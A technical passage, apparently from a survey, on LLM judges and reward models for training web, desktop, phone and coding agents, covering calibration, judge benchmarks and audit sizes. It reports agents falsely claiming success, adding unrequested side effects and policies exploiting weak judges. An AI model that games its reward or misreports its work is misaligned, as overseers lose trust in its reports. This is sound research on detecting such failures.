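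When labels are inconsistent, this loss trains the model to estimate how often labellers approved similar runs. Suppose the runs in which the agent bought the right shoes along with an unwanted warranty all look alike to the model, and a share $q$ of them are labelled "success". Their average loss is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest when the model's output $p$ equals $q$. If labellers approved 30% of these runs, the model outputs 0.3 and all of them get a reward of 0, whereas with 70% approval it outputs 0.7 and they all get a reward of 1. Training therefore removes labelling mistakes that are in the minority among similar runs, but extends mistakes that are in the majority to all of those runs.

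Comparing YES with NO amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on $p$, but developers can choose another one. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts, of which 30 are real successes:

| Threshold | Successes approved | Failures approved | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 28 of 30 | 25 of 70 | 7% | 36% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 20% | 20% | 63% |
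| 0.7 | 19 of 30 | 6 of 70 | 37% | 9% | 76% |
| 0.9 | 10 of 30 | 2 of 70 | 67% | 3% | 83% |

At a threshold of 0.5, this judge is right 80% of the time, as is WebRL's. Raising the threshold to 0.7 cuts the approved failures from 14 to 6 but also rejects five more real successes. At 0.9, two thirds of the successes get no reward. This wastes a lot of computation, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which no attempt earned a reward. If every attempt had the same chance of approval, about 36% of groups of eight would have no rewarded attempts at a threshold of 0.9, compared with 2% at 0.5.

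A higher threshold only helps if the bad runs score lower than the good ones. If the model gives the warranty runs 0.95 and most of the correct purchases less than 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 rejects most of the correct purchases and still approves every warranty run.

### Learning from a larger model's verdicts

Qi and colleagues had scripts to label their data, but no such scripts exist for live websites, and Rosset and colleagues describe human annotation of long computer-use trajectories as difficult and expensive. The usual solution is distillation, training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

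Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a proprietary OpenAI model, as the default judge for OpenWebRL. They called it only for attempts that ended properly with a final answer. Unfinished attempts got a reward of 0 without being judged, and attempts that ended because of repeated formatting errors got −1. Even so, a typical training run needed 43,200 calls and cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. One run is affordable, but comparing a dozen training setups would cost about $6,500.

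To replace GPT-4.1, they collected 12,500 trajectories from their training runs, along with GPT-4.1's verdict on each one and its reasoning. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write both the verdict and the reasoning. The model reads the instruction, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots, and a history of the agent's actions with the browser's feedback. They prompt it to trust the screenshots where they conflict with the history.

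In one example, the task was to find the dentist closest to zip code 98011 with a five-star rating. The agent searched for dentists, applied the five-star filter and reported one who was 0.2 miles away. The judge ruled the attempt a failure because the screenshots showed that the search had been centred on Quincy, Washington, the whole time, so the distance was measured from the wrong place. A judge that only checked whether the answer matched the last page would have approved it.

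On 500 held-out trajectories, the small model agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of successes it finds, was 92.1%. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 approved roughly 60% to 70% of the trajectories, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with it that often.

On average, the small model's verdicts worked about as well as its teacher's as a reward. The policy trained on them had a success rate of 68.3% across three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for the policy trained with GPT-4.1. When an untrained model of the same size was the judge, the policy learned to exploit the reward. The small judge's policy did 4.7 points better than GPT-4.1's on DeepShop but 5.2 points worse on WebVoyager. The DeepShop gain amounts to only seven of 150 tasks. The WebVoyager drop is harder to attribute to chance because that benchmark has 595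 tasks.

The 89.8% measures how often the small model agrees with its teacher, GPT-4.1, not how often it is right. If, for example, GPT-4.1 is right 85% of the time and the small model is equally likely to disagree with GPT-4.1's right and wrong verdicts, the small model is right about 78% of the time. Its accuracy could be as low as 75% if it disagrees only where GPT-4.1 is right, or as high as 95% if it disagrees only where GPT-4.1 is wrong.

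The student also learns the teacher's standard for success. If GPT-4.1 usually overlooks warranties, the student will learn to overlook them too, and the held-out test won't reveal this because GPT-4.1 also labelled the test set. The teacher's random errors tend to cancel out across thousands of examples, but they would have averaged out in reinforcement learning anyway. Distillation keeps the systematic errors, which a policy can exploit.

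Yang and colleagues also tested the small judge on AgentRewardBench, where human experts provide the labels. Its precision was 72.8%, so experts considered more than a quarter of the runs it approved to be failures, and it found 72.5% of the real successes. A prompted GPT-4o judge had a precision of 68.1% and found 80.3% of the successes. Yang and colleagues reasonably regard the small judge's result as a lower bound, because the benchmark's trajectories came from other agents, used some unfamiliar actions and lacked most of the browser feedback that the judge had learned to use. But they don't report GPT-4.1's own score on this test, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from the teacher.

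A judge trained to imitate a larger model can become more accurate than that model if some of its training signal comes from another source. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge with 4 billion parameters for desktop tasks that had scripted checks. They first had a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, judge a set of trajectories, and kept only the rulings that matched the scripts. Training the small judge to imitate these rulings raised its agreement with the scripts from 73.7% to 79.4%. Kimi-K2.6's own agreement was 75.9%.

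Wang and colleagues then trained the judge further by reinforcement learning, using the scripts' results to determine its reward. This judge can call a second model to inspect the computer after the agent has finished. It received the highest reward for a correct verdict without an inspection, and a larger penalty for a wrong verdict without an inspection than for a wrong verdict with one. Inspecting a computer can change its state, so they couldn't run the judge several times on the same case, as GRPO would require. Instead, they compared its rewards across different cases. Agreement rose to 82.0%.

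The improvement carried over only partly to other settings. On web tasks, which the judge hadn't trained on, the two stages together raised agreement from 61.5% to 62.8%. Still, filtering the teacher's verdicts takes little effort and seems worth doing wherever scripts or human labels exist for at least some of the tasks.

### Picking the best attempt and rewarding every attempt

Reward models also exist for tool tasks outside the browser. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared three ways of building one on nine text-based tasks, including web shopping, household chores in a simulator, science experiments and tool use. In each case, an agent made five attempts and the reward model picked one:

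- **Explicit modelling** uses labels from a tree search, which averages outcomes over continuations, like the step scores in *RRO*. The model learns to predict the value $V(s_t)$ of each intermediate state $s_t$ by minimising the squared error $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (\hat{V}(s_t) - V(s_t))^2$, where $\hat{V}(s_t)$ is its prediction. A squared error suits these tasks because most of them give partial credit.
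- **Implicit modelling** needs only final results, from 16 attempts per task. The reward for action $a_t$ is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant. It measures how much more probable the action is under the trained model than under the original one.
- **A prompted judge** gets no training.

Without selection, the agent's average score was 52.7. Selection raised it to 61.5 with the explicit model and 54.7 with the implicit one. Selection with the prompted judge gave 52.1, so an untrained judge of this size was no better than no selection. The explicit model's labels required much more exploration of the environment, which may explain part of its lead, but it still scored 57.6 with only 4,000 labelled states.

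Xia and colleagues trained a reward model only on web shopping, then used it to select attempts at the science experiments, which raised scores by 16.3 points. When they trained the policy itself on web shopping, its score on the science experiments fell by 44.4 points. They argue that a policy learns to produce particular action words, which may be wrong in other tasks, while a reward model only has to predict a number.

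How well a reward model picks the best of several attempts, the use discussed so far, is a poor guide to how it performs in reinforcement learning. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found this in *SWE-RM* with agents that repair software. Like WebRL's model, theirs reads a trajectory and outputs YES or NO, but they use the probability $p$ as the reward, without a threshold. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, improving the agent's results by 4.7% and 4.5%. When used as rewards, the first produced steady improvement, while the second made training unstable and eventually caused it to collapse.

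Picking the best attempt only requires the top score to go to a good one. Reinforcement learning uses every score, so Shum and colleagues measured two further properties. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration is whether scores match success rates, so that 90% of the runs with a score of 0.9 are successes. They measured it by sorting trajectories into ten bins by score and computing the expected calibration error,

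$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of trajectories in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, $\text{acc}$ is the share of real successes in the bin and $\text{conf}$ is its average score. If runs with scores around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, that bin contributes a gap of 0.3. The version that collapsed had an AUC that was lower by 0.095 and a calibration error about three times as large.

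Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why calibration matters. Each trajectory $\tau$ has a score $r(\tau)$ and a true result $c(\tau)$, which is 1 or 0. The simplest form of reinforcement learning moves the policy along the average of $r(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$, though ideally it would use $c(\tau)$ in place of $r(\tau)$. They argue that if the scores are calibrated, the average is the same with either one.

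Calibration is only useful in a judge that also separates good runs from bad ones. If a policy succeeds half the time, a judge that scores every run 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the average update is zero and the policy learns nothing. Some calibration errors are also harmless. GRPO normalizes scores within each group, so adding 0.2 to every score or halving every score changes nothing. The errors that matter are uneven ones, such as overconfidence about only one kind of run.

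The experiment can't show whether poor calibration or poor separation caused the collapse, because the second version was worse on both and was also trained on different data. Poor separation seems at least as likely a cause as poor calibration, but this is a guess. Developers should measure both properties before using a model as a reward.

The final reward model worked best alongside scripted checks, which here were software tests. With $p$ as the model's score, the reward was $1 + p$ if the tests passed, $p$ if they failed, and $p - 0.5$ if the agent didn't finish. A passing attempt therefore never scores below a failing one, and the model only ranks attempts with the same test result. The agent trained with this reward solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, compared with 51.8% when it trained on the tests alone.

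On four other benchmarks, the reward model alone was about as good as the tests alone. This is encouraging for tasks that have no tests, though the model was trained on about 100,000 trajectories labelled using tests. A poorly calibrated reward model was much worse. On Terminal Bench, for example, it led to a success rate of 15.0%, compared with 31.3% for the first model.

### What the model reads and writes

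Cui and colleagues note that the final state usually contains critical evidence of whether the agent completed the task. That supports showing the reward model only the last page, as WebRL does. In the warranty run, however, the only trace of the mistake might be a click in the list of past actions.

That list is less useful if the agent wrote part of it. This may be the case in WebRL, where actions carry comments that describe the element the agent used and quote relevant text from the page. Yang and colleagues' browser adds feedback that is better evidence because the browser computes it from changes in the page and the agent can't write it. For example, if the agent types a city into a field and the field ends up containing a different one, the browser reports the mismatch.

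An agent controls its reasoning more freely than anything else in the reward model's input, and Xia and colleagues' results suggest that the reward model can do without it. Removing the reasoning from the input lowered the average score from 61.5 to 61.1. Removing only the observations lowered it to 61.2, and removing both lowered it to 58.3. Losing 0.4 points seems worthwhile if it removes the agent's easiest way of misleading the reward model. However, these tasks are simpler than live websites, and nobody was training a policy against the reward model.

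For software repair, the whole history is text, so the reward model can read all of it if its input limit is high enough. Only 12.5% of Shum and colleagues' trajectories fitted into 32,000 tokens, the limit of several earlier reward models, while 99.5% fitted into 128,000. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 256,000 improved the success rate of the selected attempts from 67.4% to 74.4%. Much of this gain probably comes from long but correct attempts, which a model with a short limit can't score. In reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 0 to attempts that are too long to score teaches the policy to keep its attempts short.

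The other choice is whether the model gives only a verdict or explains it first. The models in WebRL and SWE-RM output a single word, which is fast, and developers can threshold that word's probability or use it directly as a score. Yang and colleagues' judge writes its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning lets a developer see why the dentist run failed, and it lets the model check the requirements one at a time. But it takes longer, and the probability of the final word is less useful as a score because the preceding text has usually already settled the verdict. A developer who needs a probability could sample several explanations and count the verdicts.

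Neither Qi and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report training the same judge with and without the explanation, so it isn't clear how much the explanation improves accuracy. It is probably worth including for tasks with many separate requirements.

### Which attempts to train on

Shum and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects reward models. Models trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes got worse at selection when they had more attempts to choose from, as Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics verifier did. Selection improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and little after that, but calibration kept improving. With 500 trajectories the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. The web judges of Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues were trained on around 12,000 trajectories each, so their yes-or-no verdicts may be usable but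 their probabilities less reliable. This comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ.

Label quality also matters. Shum and colleagues discarded every task on which no attempt had passed the tests, because the cause was usually an unfair test or a vague description. This also removes some tasks that are merely hard.

They also varied which policies produced the data. For one of the two agents they tested, mixing the agent's own trajectories with Claude Sonnet 4's was best on every measure. The mixture had an AUC of 0.804, compared with 0.785 for the agent's trajectories alone and 0.778 for Claude's alone. Its calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.148 and 0.113, respectively. For the other agent, the mixture had the best AUC, but the agent's own trajectories gave slightly better calibration and selection.

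Xia and colleagues trained their reward model only on states that an 8-billion-parameter agent had reached, and it still improved the score of a 70-billion-parameter agent from 62.4 to 74.9. This looks like a counterexample, but the reward model again only had to pick the best of five attempts, which is less demanding than providing a reward.

If a strong policy supplies most of the successes and a weak one most of the failures, the reward model can do well in training by recognising the strong policy's writing style. It would then reward that style in any policy. Including both successes and failures from each policy, ideally on the same tasks, makes this shortcut less useful. The policy being trained keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so even a good mixture goes out of date unless developers retrain the reward model on new attempts.

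The last choice is the balance between successes and failures. With the amount of data fixed, Shum and colleagues got the best overall results with two successes for every failure. The balance had little effect on AUC but a large effect on calibration. For the agent they call Qwen3-Coder-Max, the calibration error was 0.121 with two successes per failure and 0.541 with one success per eight failures.

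It would be a mistake to copy this ratio without looking at the policy's success rate. A reward model learns how common success is in its training data, and its scores are off if success is more or less common in use. Let $b$ be the share of successes in the training data and $b'$ the share among the policy's actual attempts. If successes and failures otherwise look the same in both, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

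$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Shum and colleagues' two agents succeeded on 51.6% and 67.0% of their tasks, so the 67% success rate in the training data was close to the rates in the test. This probably explains part of the result. A web agent is often much weaker at the start of reinforcement learning. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the last factor in the formula is 1/8, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a real probability of only 0.33.

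The same correction applies to the threshold. Suppose a developer trained the reward model on two successes per failure and wants to approve only runs that are more likely than not to be successes. The threshold would need to be 0.89 while the policy succeeds 20% of the time, and 0.67 once it succeeds half the time.

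## Measuring how often it misjudges success

A developer needs to know how often a judge approves failures and how often it rejects successes in order to choose a threshold or decide whether the judge is good enough to use. Developers can measure both rates by running the judge on trajectories that people have labelled. Several teams have done this for web, desktop and phone agents, and they keep finding the same few kinds of mistake.

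### Failures that judges approve

The simplest way to misjudge success is to accept the agent's claim that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database had no record of either. Advani looked for such claims in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a database that shows what changed. Nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs ended with a false claim of success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, only 3% of failed runs did.

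Advani then tested whether five models could tell these runs from real successes. None reached an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The test is harder than ordinary judging because it leaves out the failures that the agent admitted. Advani attributes the poor results to confident language misleading the judges. Runs with phrases like "successfully" got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whatever the outcome. But confident language can't be the only cause, because some judges saw the run without its closing message, others received the full task specification, and neither group got above 0.65. The judges may just be bad at checking a long log of tool calls against what the customer wanted.

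When a run is long, the judge can also miss the one screenshot that matters. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent researching an image-captioning model reported in its final answer a 6.2% improvement on a standard captioning score, but the abstract of the model's paper, which the agent had opened during the run, gave 2.8%. Nothing else about the run looks wrong, so a judge that skips that screenshot will probably approve it. The judge that comes with WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, reads only the last 30 screenshots by default, so in a run with 47 it skips the first 17.

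Judges also accept near-matches. In one example from *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), which tests judges on desktop tasks, an agent was told to enlarge the text on the screen but magnified the whole screen. The judge approved, apparently because it lacked the information that Ubuntu has separate settings for text size and magnification. Judges also make this mistake for other reasons. A web agent studied by Lù and colleagues was told to open the product in the second row and second column. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted the claim.

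Side effects are easy to overlook because the requested work is often fine. In one of Rosset and colleagues' tasks, an agent was asked to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops. It also put the sensor in a shopping cart, which nobody had asked for. Asking the judge about side effects may not help much. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to flag them, experts agreed with only about 7% of the side effects it flagged, so penalising every flagged run would have punished mostly harmless ones. A current model would presumably do better, but its ability to detect side effects needs to be tested separately.

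Finally, a judge can decide that a task is finished because the page looks like the end of it. When Lù and colleagues' agent stopped with a box of cereal in the cart, the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. Judges of phone agents also often approved failures because of how a screen looked. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, 18 of these were failures that the judges approved, and in 8 of them the judges had relied on a superficial visual match. With Qwen2.5-VL, there were 71 such failures. The judges relied on a visual match in 17, the agent broke a condition in the instruction (such as a requirement to choose the "nearest" parking lot) in 27, and the agent completed only part of the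 task in the other 27.

### Successes that judges reject

In the same analysis, GPT-5-mini mostly made the opposite error, wrongly rejecting 30 successes. Three causes account for 28 of these. In 12 cases, the judges relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. In 9, the successful result didn't look the way the judges expected. In 7, the agent had made the right change but the screenshots didn't show it.

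Judges that work only from screenshots have trouble with changes that the screenshots don't show. In one *CUARewardBench* run, the agent correctly compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file size. The benchmark's other examples are less excusable. In one, the judge inferred the agent's actions from consecutive screenshots and wrongly concluded that the agent had never clicked "OK". In another, the same judge recognised that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, but then reasoned further and reached the wrong verdict.

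Scripts also reject successful runs, as earlier audits showed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that the scripts of five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. They found that 10.7% of the runs had succeeded and another 4.7% involved broken tasks, so about 15% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). In one case, a WebArena script rejected an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum.

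The 10.7% is a share of rejected runs, while a false-negative rate is a share of successful runs, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a script never approves a failure, and 10.7% of the runs it rejects are successes. If it approves 60 runs out of 100, it has missed about 4 of 64 successes, a false-negative rate of 7%. If it approves only 20, it has missed about 9 of 29, or 30%.

### Four benchmarks for judges

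Most of the published error rates come from four sets of labelled trajectories:

| Benchmark | Trajectories | Judges tested | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentRewardBench (2025) | 1,302 on the web | 12 | Best precision 69.8% |
| *CUARewardBench* (2025) | 272 on desktops | 7 models, with up to two prompts each | Best precision of a single judge 82.9% |
| CUAVerifierBench (2026) | 246 on the web | 3, two of them with two models each | False-positive rates from near 0 to 60% |
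| MobileJudgeBench (2026) | 931 on phones | 30 (6 methods with 5 models each) | Accuracy from 76.4% to 90.9% |

A GPT-4o judge had a precision of 69.8% on AgentRewardBench and found 83.1% of the successes. Its precision was 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic tasks in business software, but only 63.0% on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on images. The small judge that Yang and colleagues trained has since reached 72.8% overall, slightly above the 70% ceiling of 2025.

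The best single judge in *CUARewardBench* was GLM-4.5V, an open model with 106 billion parameters. It approved 16.5% of the failures and rejected 23% of the successes. A model trained specifically to judge desktop agents did much worse, approving only 20% of the successes, probably because its training data came from just 43 tasks, all in the Chrome browser. *CUARewardBench* also tested a panel of three judges that gave a verdict only when all three agreed. This raised precision to 89.8%, but the published rates imply that the panel gave no verdict on about a third of the runs.

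Wang and colleagues built the MobileJudgeBench set. The most accurate judge tested on it was also one of the simplest. It gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the actions and up to 48 screenshots, but still marked about 15% of the failed runs as successes.

Accuracy alone is not enough to choose a judge for training, because judges with similar accuracy can make different kinds of errors. On MobileJudgeBench, one method running on Qwen2.5-VL was right 80.1% of the time, and another running on GPT-5-mini was right 78.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues' precision and recall figures imply that the Qwen judge approved 40% of the failures and rejected 2% of the successes, while the GPT judge approved 6% of the failures and rejected 36% of the successes.

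Rosset and colleagues used both parts of CUAVerifierBench, in-house and Browserbase, to compare their own judge with two established ones. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge picks out the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the full list of actions, but not the final answer. Rosset and colleagues ran both with their usual models and then with the newer GPT-5.2:

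| Judge and model | False positives, in-house | False negatives, in-house | False positives, Browserbase | False negatives, Browserbase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The false-negative rates for Browserbase are imprecise. The published figures imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs succeeded, so rates of 0.12 and 0.18 differ by a single run.

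### Why a stronger model rejected more successes

With GPT-5.2, false positives fell and false negatives rose for both judges on both sets. On the in-house set, the WebVoyager judge approved 10% of the failures, down from 45%, but rejected 44% of the successes, up from 24%.

A model that reads screenshots more carefully finds more real mistakes, but it also finds more trivial ones, and the prompts may not give enough guidance on which matter. Rosset and colleagues' own judge failed many runs over minor issues, such as an agent's unproven assumption that most Coursera courses can be audited for free, so they had to add rules that separated nitpicks from critical failures. The WebVoyager and WebJudge prompts stayed the same when the model changed, so GPT-5.2 applied its default standard, which seems to be strict.

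A stricter prompt can cause this trade-off even when the model stays the same. In *CUARewardBench*, a more demanding prompt cut Qwen2.5-VL-32B's false-positive rate from 35% to 18% but raised its false-negative rate from 19% to 31%.

Subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of successes that the judge approves helps show whether an upgrade has improved the judge or only made it stricter. The difference is zero for a judge that guesses. On the in-house set, switching to the stronger GPT-5.2 raised the difference from 0.31 to 0.46 for the WebVoyager judge, which got better at telling successes from failures. For WebJudge, the difference fell from 0.45 to 0.36, so the switch mostly made that judge stricter.

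The stricter WebVoyager judge would still be the better reward for a weak policy. Out of 100 attempts with 20 successes, the GPT-4o version would approve about 15 successes and 36 failures, while the stricter GPT-5.2 version would approve about 11 successes and 8 failures. Rejecting 4 more successes seems worthwhile to avoid rewarding 28 failures.

### How precision depends on the policy

The last example depends on the policy's success rate. If the policy succeeds on a share $b$ of its attempts, and the judge approves a share $t$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures, then

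$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

WebJudge with o4-mini has $t = 0.67$ and $f = 0.22$ on the in-house set. With those rates, its precision would be:

| Policy's success rate | Successes approved per 1,000 attempts | Failures approved per 1,000 attempts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 34 | 209 | 14% |
| 20% | 134 | 176 | 43% |
| 60% | 402 | 88 | 82% |

When the agent succeeds on 20% of its runs, more than half of the runs that the judge rewards are failures, compared with fewer than one in five when the agent succeeds on 60%. The judge is equally good at telling successes from failures in both cases, but at the lower success rate it sees twice as many failures that it could mistake for successes.

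This also happened with real data. The published figures imply that the original WebVoyager judge had a precision of about 70% on the in-house set and about 22% on the Browserbase set. Its false-positive rate was worse on Browserbase, but most of the drop comes from the lower share of successes, which was about 57% in-house and 16% on Browserbase. If its error rates had stayed at their in-house levels, its precision with 16% successes would have been about 24%.

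Balanced benchmarks therefore overstate precision for a policy that usually fails. About half of the runs in *CUARewardBench* and MobileJudgeBench are successes. With the same error rates, GLM-4.5V's precision of 82.9% would fall to about 54% for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time. Developers should use the two error rates to calculate precision for their own policy.

### Published success rates depend on the judge

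Benchmarks for web agents often use a model as the judge, so errors like these end up in published scores. Rosset and colleagues used their own judge, the Universal Verifier, to rejudge two agents' runs on three benchmarks. The agents were Fara-7B, a small model built for computer use, and one that ran on GPT-5. Online-Mind2Web, like WebVoyager, consists of tasks on live websites.

| Benchmark | Fara-7B, benchmark's judge | Fara-7B, Universal Verifier | GPT-5, benchmark's judge | GPT-5, Universal Verifier |
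| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% | 62.5% | 39.9% |

Fara-7B's score on WebVoyager halves when the Universal Verifier replaces the benchmark's judge. The same change widens GPT-5's lead on WebVoyager from 16 points to 33 and narrows its lead on WebTailBench from 23 points to 17.

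The true rates are probably somewhere in between, because the Universal Verifier rejects about three in ten real successes. A judge with known error rates approves a share $a = t\,b + f(1-b)$ of all runs, so the true success rate is

$$b = \frac{a - f}{t - f}.$$

If the Universal Verifier has the same error rates on WebVoyager as on the two labelled sets, Fara-7B's true success rate there is about 55% or 49%, depending on the set. These estimates are rough because neither set contains WebVoyager tasks, but both are far below 74.6%.

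The same correction is unreliable for the WebVoyager judge's own score. It gives a true success rate of about 95% with the judge's in-house error rates and 52% with its Browserbase rates. The correction divides by $t - f$, which is only about 0.3 for this judge, so small errors in the rates become large errors in the result. It therefore works only for judges that separate successes from failures fairly well.

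The choice of judge can also change how agents rank. When Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of phone agent and benchmark by success rate, some moved by as many as 13 places depending on the judge. The most accurate judge produced almost the same order as the human labels (a rank correlation of 0.97). A judge's overall accuracy predicted how well it ranked agents, but its precision alone did not. This may be because a judge that is equally strict with every agent can still put them in the right order.

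### Agreement that doesn't carry over

Developers usually adjust a judge's prompt until it agrees well with a small set of human labels, then report the agreement on that set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Its judge, which rates code quality from 1 to 5, matched the reference rating exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 are part of the 54, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

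Tuning may not explain the whole drop. Agreement of 80% on 15 items means 12 matches, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. The reference ratings for the other 39 directories also came from a model that Wahi had calibrated on the human ratings, so the judge may have faced a slightly different standard. And rating code on a five-point scale is a different task from judging an agent's run. In both tasks, though, examples used to write the prompt surely shouldn't count as evidence that it works.

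The WebVoyager judge is a closer example. Its developers compared it with human labels on 300 tasks and found 85.3% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. On the Browserbase runs, Rosset and colleagues found 48% agreement and a kappa of 0.13. The two evaluations used different agents and tasks, and different people decided what counted as success. All of these also change when a developer adopts a published judge.

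Many training papers give only one agreement figure. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, trained web agents with GPT-4o as the judge and report that it agreed with people 88% of the time. That figure is compatible with very different rewards. If 30 of every 100 runs were successes and all 12 errors were false positives, the judge's precision would be 71%. If all 12 were false negatives, its precision would be 100%, but it would have missed 40% of the successes.

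It also matters which runs the sample came from. *ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to filter desktop runs for training data. People checked 100 runs and found that the judge was right about 87 of them (95% confidence interval 79.0% to 92.2%). The sample appears to come from runs the judge had already accepted, so the 87% is best read as precision. That is the right number for deciding whether to train on the accepted runs, but it doesn't measure how many good runs the judge rejected.

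### How many runs to audit

Suppose a team checks 100 failed runs and finds that the judge correctly rejected all of them. The false-positive rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent failures is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

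| Failures checked, no errors found | False-positive rate could still be |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a 3% false-positive rate may be harmful early in training. If the policy succeeds on 5% of its attempts and the judge approves 70% of those successes, the judge's precision at that rate is only 55%.

Only failures count toward $n$. If a policy succeeds 60% of the time, a team has to label about 250 randomly chosen runs to get 100 failures. The in-house part of CUAVerifierBench has 140 runs but only about 60 failures, so even a judge that labeled all of those failures correctly could have a false-positive rate of 5%.

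Once the audit finds some errors, the error rate is more uncertain than people tend to expect. With 5 errors in 100 failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. Estimating a rate of around 10% to within 3 percentage points takes nearly 400 failures.

An audit that includes repeated attempts at the same task is less informative than its size suggests, because a judge that misreads one attempt is likely to misread the others too. GRPO produces about eight attempts per task, so it is better to check one attempt from each of 100 tasks than eight from each of 13. Wang and colleagues accounted for this in MobileJudgeBench by resampling whole tasks, rather than single runs, to compute their confidence intervals.

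It usually makes sense to sample the approved and rejected runs separately, since a random sample may contain few of one kind. Suppose the judge approved 250 of 1,000 runs. The team labels 100 of the approved runs and finds that 80% are real successes, which is the judge's estimated precision. It then labels 100 of the rejected runs and finds that 10% are successes. Scaled to all 1,000 runs, these rates give 200 correct approvals, 50 wrong approvals, 75 missed successes and 675 correct rejections. The false-positive rate is 50/725, or about 7%, and the false-negative rate is 75/275, or about 27%.

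Errors in the human labels limit how precisely auditors can measure a judge's error rates. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of the phone runs in MobileJudgeBench before they discussed their differences. If auditors mislabel 5% of the runs, they can't tell a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% from one with a rate of 3%, however many runs they check. Rechecking every run where the judge and the label disagree takes little work and corrects some of these errors, but it misses the runs where both are wrong.

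A clean audit is also weak evidence about rare mistakes. Suppose that in 1% of a policy's failures the agent bought the right shoes but added an unwanted warranty, and that the judge approves every such run. An audit of 100 failures has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even if the audit finds one, the problem looks minor because the measured false-positive rate is only about 1%. But that rate reflects the policy's current behavior, and training on the judge's verdicts can make these failures more common by rewarding them.

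## What wrong rewards do to the policy

Two judges with the same error rates can produce very different policies. Random mistakes usually just slow training, but mistakes that depend on something the policy can control can stall training or even destroy an ability the policy already had. The controlled experiments on this use arithmetic, mathematics and short programs, because on these tasks researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with the truth throughout training.

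### Random errors

Suppose that every failure has the same chance $f$ of being approved, whatever the agent did, and every success has the same chance $m$ of being rejected. Let $c$ be the true reward (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and $r$ the proxy reward. The average proxy reward is $f$ for a failure and $1-m$ for a success, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = f + (1 - f - m)\,c = f + J\,c.$$

$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, or equivalently the difference used earlier to compare judges. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that approves failures at a higher rate than successes.

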